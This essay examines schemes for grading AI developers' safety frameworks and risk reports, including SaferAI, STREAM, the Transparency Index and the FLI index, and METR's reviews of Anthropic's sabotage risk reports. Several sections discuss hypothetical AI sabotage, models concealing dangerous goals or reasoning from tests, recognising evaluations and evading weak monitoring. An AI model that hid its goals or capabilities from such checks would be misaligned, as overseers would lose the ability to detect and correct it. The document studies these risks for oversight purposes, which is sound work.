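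Each criterion gets a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The description of each letter covers how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. These considerations can support different grades. If a company works very hard on robustness but its framework is still weak because nobody knows how to do better, one grader could reasonably give it a B and another a D.

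Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. A survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, gives an average grade and a spread for each criterion. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see each other's grades and anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. A Delphi study would be especially useful for measuring agreement, because the organisers would have grades from before and after the discussion. But participants may move towards the views of the most prominent experts rather than the best arguments.

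They also warn that different graders may give inconsistent scores, because concepts such as robustness are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. Peterson's reviewers in Estonia also had difficulty distinguishing the middle grades.

The rubric has no weights and no overall grade. Alaga and colleagues give the example of a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else, which would not deserve praise. If A is 4 and F is 0, its average is 2.9, or about a B. In a footnote they suggest multiplying the scores for three groups of criteria instead, each with its own weight:

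total = (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Effectiveness covers credibility and robustness, so this framework would get zero, which seems right. But the weights in the formula don't affect the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, doubles every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise it to a power.

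Nobody seems to have published grades from the rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists it as one of two sets of criteria that their creators proposed but did not apply. The warning about inconsistent scores is plausible, but it has therefore not been tested.

### SaferAI's percentages

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governance.

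Each company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and its total is a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have got 54%. Scores are low partly by design, because the benchmark is what older high-risk industries do after decades of practice.

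One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is that a framework should state the most risk the company is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion, though a framework that clearly accepted a 50% chance of a million deaths a year would meet it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes are any good. A company could therefore score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

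They also take commitments at face value, although firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. A high score therefore means that a company has made many specific promises, and someone else has to check whether it kept them.

A grader who follows the wording of the scale still has to judge quality, using only the text of a policy. To earn 75%, an approach should demonstrate "expertise and careful consideration", and 90% is for implementation that appears "robust, and mature".

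One researcher made the first scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team iterated "until disagreements were minimal". That is more checking than many studies of environmental statements had, but the team can't calculate a kappa from these scores because no two researchers scored the same criterion independently. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% may accept it even if they would have given 25% themselves.

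Using different scorers for different areas also makes the areas hard to compare. The best practices in governance add up to 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still in development. That is reasonable, but the governance scorer may also have been more generous. The reviewers' stated task was to check consistency across companies, which might not reveal a difference between scorers.

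Small differences in grading could also reverse the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, moving one of them from 50% to 75% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes could be enough. Graders could easily differ that much, since Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always sharp.

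Their strongest safeguard is that they publish their reasons. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, readers can see the score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. An outsider could regrade a sample from the same frameworks without seeing the scores, then calculate agreement with the published ones. Readers can also check for favouritism towards G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, because SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

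### STREAM and the reporting of dangerous-capability tests

System cards include scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | One thing the report should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
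| Threat relevance | 3 | An example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation (getting the model to show its full ability) | 3 | The safeguards that were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of statistical uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The scores of human experts, if any took the test |
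| Results interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

Graders score each benchmark separately on the first five groups of criteria, and the whole report once on the sixth. A criterion is worth 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a list of minimum information and a further list for full credit. For example, the criterion on human experts who took a test requires at least their number and qualifications, and full credit also requires an account of how the developer recruited them. A report that covers recruitment in detail but omits the qualifications gets 0, because partial credit requires all the minimum information.

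These lists are much more specific than Lee and Colley's descriptions of each grade, so a STREAM grader doesn't have to decide whether missing qualifications are a "minor" or a "significant" omission. The grader still needs some judgement, because full credit requires "all or most" of the further information.

McCaslin and colleagues also settled two questions on which equally careful graders could disagree. Graders consider only the report, so a human baseline published in a separate paper doesn't count. The trial of the package for land-use plans showed that reading other documents can change a grade a lot. Graders also don't mark a developer down for leaving out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

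No benchmark has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the model's answers and three only if another model does. Three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there isn't. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies, whereas Lee and Colley marked fewer than half of their items as essential.

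### A good STREAM score for a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply with STREAM even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM measures completeness, so a developer could choose 40 easy questions, prompt the model badly, draw the wrong conclusion and still get a high score by describing each step.

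A real case comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting in virology, using questions with one correct choice. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct choice. This time o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. STREAM requires a report to disclose when a developer has changed the usual form of a test. Disclosure would have earned OpenAI the credit and warned readers, but the easier version would still have hidden the difference between the models. (SecureBio published its recommended version only after OpenAI's report came out.)

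Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with other Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people, so readers could not tell from its chart how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, though on one of them the people had taken a harder version.

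Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which they chose partly because they were among the most detailed available. They counted fully and partly satisfied criteria together.

| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark |

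The counts are therefore not STREAM scores. A count of 11 criteria out of 20 could correspond to anything from 5.5 to 11 points. Across all three reports, Reed and colleagues found that at least one benchmark fully satisfied eight criteria, and at least partly satisfied 16 of 23. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the concrete results that would have falsified its conclusion.

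One of McCaslin and colleagues' goals was for independent graders to usually reach similar conclusions. They had five people score two reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified the draft in response to their feedback. Like the Manchester trials, this was a way to improve the wording and not a test of the final version. McCaslin and colleagues don't report how often the five graders agreed, which is odd because one of STREAM's criteria is that developers should state the level of agreement between people who grade a model's answers.

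In the later study, two analysts graded most of the benchmarks separately. Only one analyst made the first assessment of Gemini, for lack of time. All three authors then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disputes by majority vote. They also sent the results to the companies and considered any objections. Reed and colleagues say that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades, but they don't report a measure of agreement between the analysts.

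They could probably calculate one for the other two reports from their original sheets. It would be a best case, because all three had also helped to write STREAM. Company safety teams or government officials using the standard for the first time might well agree with each other less.

### The transparency index and its kappa

The best evidence on reviewer agreement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is only partly about safety. It scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from energy use and training data to tests for dangerous capabilities. Of these indicators, 34 cover how a company built its model, and the rest cover the model itself and how people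 use it.

Each indicator is worth one point, so the total is also a percentage. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The indicators also changed, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says that the team made several of them stricter. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

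The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) scored ten companies on 100 indicators each. In their initial decisions, the scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, which the paper calls "substantial". These figures imply that about 55% agreement would be expected by chance.

Wan and colleagues report 89.4% agreement between two independent scorers in 2025. If each scorer awarded about 41% of the points, which was the final average, kappa would be roughly 0.78. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, when the average score was 37%, which is close to the published kappa. Chance agreement therefore probably doesn't fully explain the improvement from 2023 to 2025.

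Even with this level of agreement, scorers could reach different totals for a company. They disagreed on about 15 indicators per company in 2023 and about 11 in 2025. If one scorer had been stricter every time, their totals for a company would have differed by that much. Disagreements usually cancel out in part, but the published figures don't show how often they did, because they measure agreement on indicators, not totals.

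Agreement was probably high because the questions are narrow and have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a company has published the size of its training data. The agreement score of 0.67 is evidence that people can grade disclosure fairly consistently, but it provides little evidence about how well they could grade an argument.

A company can also influence its score by helping the scorers. For the 2025 edition, most companies prepared their own reports. The team gathered information on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand. Companies that prepared reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. They may be more transparent, or they may just have made the answers easier to find.

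### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest scheme. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. Their evidence covered 37 indicators and included company documents, outside benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

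| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The reviewers read the evidence for a domain, decide for themselves how much each indicator matters and give each company one letter grade for the domain, rather than grading each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the company's total. The four indicators on safety frameworks together therefore count for as much in the total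 as the ten on information sharing.

Experts can choose their own weights, which lets them respond to something unusual but also means that two experts who agree on every fact can give different grades. In the domain of current harms, one might care most about safety benchmark scores and the other about lawsuits over users' suicides. Their grades for OpenAI could then differ by a whole letter, and a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or about what is important. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between experts' discretion and consistency.

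Unlike STREAM, the institute lets its reviewers judge quality. One of them called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Others criticised the industry's reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". These comments are about whether an argument works, but the final grade combines them with judgements about conduct and disclosure, so readers can't tell from a C whether the argument was weak or the company just didn't publish it.

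For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's four areas and evidence but had its own panel assign the grades. This allows a rough comparison of the two schemes.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Panel's grade for safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two schemes rank the companies in almost the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places. Their standards are very different, since 34% would be an F in most American classrooms. Some companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments, and Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause, so the panel wasn't grading exactly the same documents. The panel also used SaferAI's evidence, so the similar order supports either scheme less than it would if the two had worked independently.

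Rankings can differ much more when schemes use different evidence, even if each is right about what it measures. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers companies' wider safety practices. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. They attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments, while other schemes also count things such as safety research.

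### Is 2.28 better than 2.01?

OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 in the Summer 2026 index, a little less than the step from a C to a C+. Whether that lead is meaningful depends on how much the reviewers differed, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. In the two invented panels below, each reviewer gave both companies an overall score. Each number is one reviewer's score for OpenAI minus their score for Google DeepMind.

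| | Reviewer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.27 |
| Panel B | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | -0.3 | -0.4 | -0.7 | +0.27 |

Panels A and B could both produce the published scores of 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Everyone on Panel A thought OpenAI was slightly better, while Panel B split four to three in OpenAI's favor. If each panel is a random sample of the experts the institute could have asked, the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's average lead is 0.20 to 0.34 with Panel A and -0.43 to 0.98 with Panel B. A different group of seven experts could easily have reversed Panel B's ranking.

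The useful figure is the spread of the differences between each reviewer's grades for the two companies. If some reviewers are harsh and others lenient, but all of them put OpenAI 0.3 ahead, the grades for each company will vary widely even though the panel agrees completely on the order. The institute could publish the standard deviation of the differences, or how many reviewers preferred each company, while keeping the reviewers anonymous.

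Unlike in the example, not every reviewer graded every domain, and the report doesn't give the number who graded each one. If only three did, one reviewer changing a grade by a full letter would move a company's score in that domain by 0.33 and its overall score by about 0.06. The domains are also hard to compare when different reviewers graded them. The institute calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry, which may be true, but the experts who graded it may also have been stricter.

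Large gaps between scores are more reliable than small ones. Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 are so far apart that ordinary disagreement between reviewers is very unlikely to explain the difference. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, is so small that one reviewer changing one company's grade by one step in one domain could account for most or all of it.

The overall letter grades also depend on how the institute rounds scores. The results table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, while the accompanying text gives it a C+. The table seems to round down, since a C+ starts at 2.3. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+ and raise Anthropic to a B-. It would also raise xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) from an F to a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail. Two of the report's headline findings, that three companies failed and that none got above a C+, therefore depend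 partly on this choice.

Changes in grades over time are uncertain for similar reasons. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, missing the higher grade by 0.02. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and one reviewer. OpenAI may have become worse, but a few slightly higher scores from the panel would have kept it at a C+.

### Which schemes grade the argument?

Mowshowitz objected to Claim 1 in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during tests. A good test of each scheme is whether its graders would notice this problem.

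SaferAI's graders wouldn't read the risk report, because they assess only frameworks. A scorer for the transparency index could give credit for disclosing the tests. If someone extended STREAM to cover misalignment, its graders would check whether the report gave the number of tasks, the prompts and the results that would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Such details would help a critic like Mowshowitz, but the report wouldn't lose a point even if the objection was correct. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could take the objection into account, but it would have little effect on a grade that averages many other things.

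GovAI's credibility criterion comes closest. A grader who applied it to Claim 1 would have to decide whether the test results support the conclusion, and a good answer to Mowshowitz would raise the grade. But the rubric is for frameworks, and nobody knows whether two graders would agree. METR's reviewers assess arguments like this one but don't grade them.

| Scheme | What graders score | Scale and combination | Graders | Published agreement | Argument, disclosure or policy? |
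| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI rubric, 2024 | Safety frameworks: 7 criteria, 21 indicators | A–F for each criterion; no overall grade | Experts in a survey or Delphi study, or auditors | None; apparently never applied | Policy, including the argument that it would work |
| SaferAI ratings, 2025 | Safety frameworks: 65 criteria | 0–100%; weighted average | Two initial scorers, each for different areas, and two people who check | None | Policy: whether the commitments are there and how firm they are |
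| STREAM, 2025 | Reports of chemical and biological benchmarks: 28 criteria | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion | Usually two analysts, then a group of three | None | Disclosure |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023–2025 | Companies' disclosures: 100 indicators | One point each; simple total | Two scorers, then replies from companies | 85.2% and a kappa of 0.67 in 2023; 89.4% in 2025 | Disclosure |
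| Future of Life Institute index, Summer 2026 | Companies: 37 indicators in 6 domains | Letter for each domain; averages of reviewers, then of domains | Seven experts, not all in every domain | None; individual grades confidential | A mixture of conduct, policy, disclosure and argument |

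## Expert reviews of risk reports without grades

Unlike most of the scoring schemes, METR judges whether the argument in a risk report works. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it reviewed four Anthropic documents: the pilot report, a separate report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the risk reports of February and August 2026. Its reviewers explain in prose what they think is wrong with the argument and say whether they agree with the conclusion, but they give no overall letter grade or score.

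### What METR receives and checks

The pilot review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers: the report with and without its planned redactions, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed a capability threshold.

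METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that nobody had directly rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such training could make the reasoning look misleadingly innocent. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

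One interview is weak evidence, but METR's follow-up questions uncovered a mistake that a grader with only the first draft would have had no reason to suspect. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

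In the pilot and Opus 4.6 reviews, METR judged each major claim in three ways.

| What METR judges | Question | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy of information | Is the evidence clear, or could Anthropic easily settle an ambiguity by sharing more? | Sufficient, significant issues, critical issues |
| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and does Anthropic describe the strength of its evidence accurately? | Sufficient, significant issues, critical issues |
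| Agreement | Does evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly support the claim? | Agree, mostly agree, uncertain |

Adequacy of information is close to completeness, and analytical rigour is close to soundness. Agreement is about whether the claim is true, which METR can judge using evidence that isn't in the report. Because the labels are separate, readers can see when METR accepts a claim but not the argument for it.

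A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either report. (In the pilot review it called the middle label "non-critical".)

When reviewing redactions, METR asks what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are justified, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements. The redactions in the pilot report were small, and METR thought they were reasonable. Only two affected its assessment. They concerned how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed.

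The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought that disclosing the redacted text would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also had a minor objection to labeling one redaction "for public safety reasons", since it protected the company's operational security too.

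### October 2025: the pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine pathways and made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

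METR labelled 16 claims, including the conclusions and the pathways. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It found the reasoning sufficient for 13 of the 16.

METR's main objection was that Anthropic had ruled out concealment only on complex tasks. It thought a model might have bad motives that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that this might not require anything complex. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't realised it was being tested.

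Some objections concerned evidence that was true but weak. Anthropic had deliberately trained models to behave oddly to test whether auditors could find the behaviour, and they did. METR replied that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that the auditors would notice something rare or subtle. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited competence. METR thought this was barely any evidence of how well the model could carry out a complex task.

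The reviewers also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that tampering with safety research or training data would be complex. A model's poor performance on complex tasks doesn't show that it would fail at a simple one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, but the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original 23, and METR had added some new ones. This is good evidence that the review improved the report. It also means that the published review describes a better document than the one METR first received, much as a reconciled grade omits the reviewers' initial judgments.

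### Two reviews of the pilot report

Anthropic published METR's review together with an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, so the pilot is a rare case of two teams reviewing the same AI safety document. The internal reviewers could draw on their knowledge of the company, but they were assessing their own employer. METR had to ask Anthropic for information and could not directly verify some of the answers, such as the estimates of computation.

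The two reviews can't show how much independent reviewers agree. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so any criticism that appears in both may have come from that draft. Calculating a kappa would also require both teams to label the same claims on the same scale.

If the reviews had been independent, Anthropic could have estimated how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the internal team had listed 10 faults and METR 12, with six on both lists. METR would have found 60% of the internal team's faults. If its 12 faults were also 60% of all faults, there would be 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different faults, so about four would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate is too low if one team has read the other's list or if some faults are so obvious that everyone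 finds them, because both increase the overlap.

METR also saw a draft of the internal review of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic's August 2026 report included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer may catch errors in reasoning, but Claude's opinion is not independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

### March 2026: two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic argued in its sabotage risk report that the risk of catastrophes substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed two versions of the report separately under the same title, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One review covers the version of 11 February, and the other covers a revised version that METR received on 3 March. METR recommends the first because it covers the report as originally received. Having a review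 of the original version fixes the problem with the pilot review, where readers could see only the final result.

METR labelled 15 claims in each review. Four of them are the general claims that Anthropic's argument rests on, and METR found the information sufficient for all four. Its other labels for these four claims were as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | 11 February version | 3 March version |
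| --- | --- | --- |
| Its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Significant issues with rigour; mostly agree | Rigour sufficient; agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Rigour sufficient; agree | Rigour sufficient; agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues with rigour; uncertain | Significant issues with rigour; uncertain |
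| The model's limits, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues with rigour; agree | Significant issues with rigour; agree |

METR's labels for the claim about training improved. METR had objected that the argument focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages of training might also cause misalignment. In its review of the March version, METR agrees with the claim and does not repeat the objection, presumably because Anthropic had changed the argument.

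The claim about hiding goals matters more. Anthropic's tests had found no sign of dangerous goals but, as in the August report, this is reassuring only if the model couldn't have concealed them. METR remained unconvinced of that because it thought Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios. It also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

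Under an essential-item rule, a failure on this claim could have been enough to fail the whole report. METR combined its judgements less mechanically and agreed with the conclusion. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability coming to light. A few weeks without incident provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophes, but slightly more about smaller incidents, which should be more common if the model has dangerous goals.

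METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave little convincing evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's own staff, and the report made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. Anthropic also didn't say how much or what kind of misbehaviour would have counted as a sign of dangerous goals.

### Answers that only the reviewers saw

METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Some of Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or soften objections, even though the report didn't include that information.

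For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic explained how people had reviewed the results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found no sign that these were more worrying than the rest.

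METR was right to consider the answers when deciding whether it agreed, but using them to raise the label for adequacy of information is harder to justify. That label is "sufficient" for every claim it covers, but someone with only the public report might reasonably have given a lower rating. A rubric could avoid this problem by having reviewers label the information twice, once for the public version and once for everything they have seen.

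In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably exaggerated Opus 4.6's ability to do suspicious tasks without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. A reviewer can describe both effects in a paragraph, but they might leave a single grade unchanged.

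### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The next review covered one section of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, mostly because of how Anthropic used a staff survey.

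According to METR, the survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The sample size alone can matter a lot. If all 15 employees in a sample say that a model can't replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff could still think that it can (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That assumes Anthropic picked the 15 at random and that employees are good judges of the matter.

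Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a survey of 16 people, this would change the upper limit by only about one percentage point, so the mistake matters mainly because it suggests that the checking was weak.

METR's more basic objection was that the argument covered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and this could contribute to the same danger. Even a perfect survey about full automation would therefore miss part of the risk.

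METR said it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic then planned changes to the section, but METR's updated review still found the support inadequate.

This verdict shows a weakness in the severity labels. METR called the problems "significant", and under its earlier definitions an issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion. If METR already accepts the conclusion on other grounds, no flaw in the argument can be critical, however serious. It would be better to call an issue critical if it means the report's own evidence does not support the conclusion. By that standard, the February section had at least one critical issue.

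When METR reviewed the report, it had about three months of evidence that Anthropic lacked in February. Reviewers can fairly use later evidence to judge whether the risk was low, but not to judge how well Anthropic argued from the evidence it had.

### October 2026: misalignment in the August report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on this risk using only the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it requested only small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

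The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but for different reasons from Anthropic's. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on safeguards or on training meant to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

Of the eight claims in the August report, this relies mostly on those about the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the claims that hidden misalignment is unlikely or that safeguards would stop the harm. The difference matters for the next model because good safeguards might also protect against a somewhat stronger model, but an argument that a model is too weak to cause harm no longer holds once models are capable enough. A reader who knew only that Anthropic and METR had both called the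 risk "low" would not know which claims that conclusion depended on.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these points in its own list of limitations. It says that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The internal version also contained examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone grading the public report could therefore have graded its monitoring claims too high without making any mistake. With Opus 4.6, private information had mostly reassured METR. Since withheld evidence can move a verdict either way, graders can't correct for it by always marking a redacted report up or down.

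### November 2026: automated research in the August report

METR had much more information, including the private report and extensive other data from Anthropic, when it reviewed the August section on automated R&D. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the report understated how much AI research had accelerated.

Anthropic rated this risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes the company as noticeably less sure of its rating than before. It also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

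A doubling in the speed of AI progress could put Anthropic over its early warning threshold. In its public report, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

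Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97. If its standard error were 0.2, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, though probably not enough to make the threshold irrelevant. The precision of the wording misled readers, but a completeness checklist would record only that the report addressed the threshold.

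At the same time, METR published a separate study of the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The study includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it couldn't.

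Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, the team wasn't unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can see this range, but not all the evidence that led most of the team to choose about two. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

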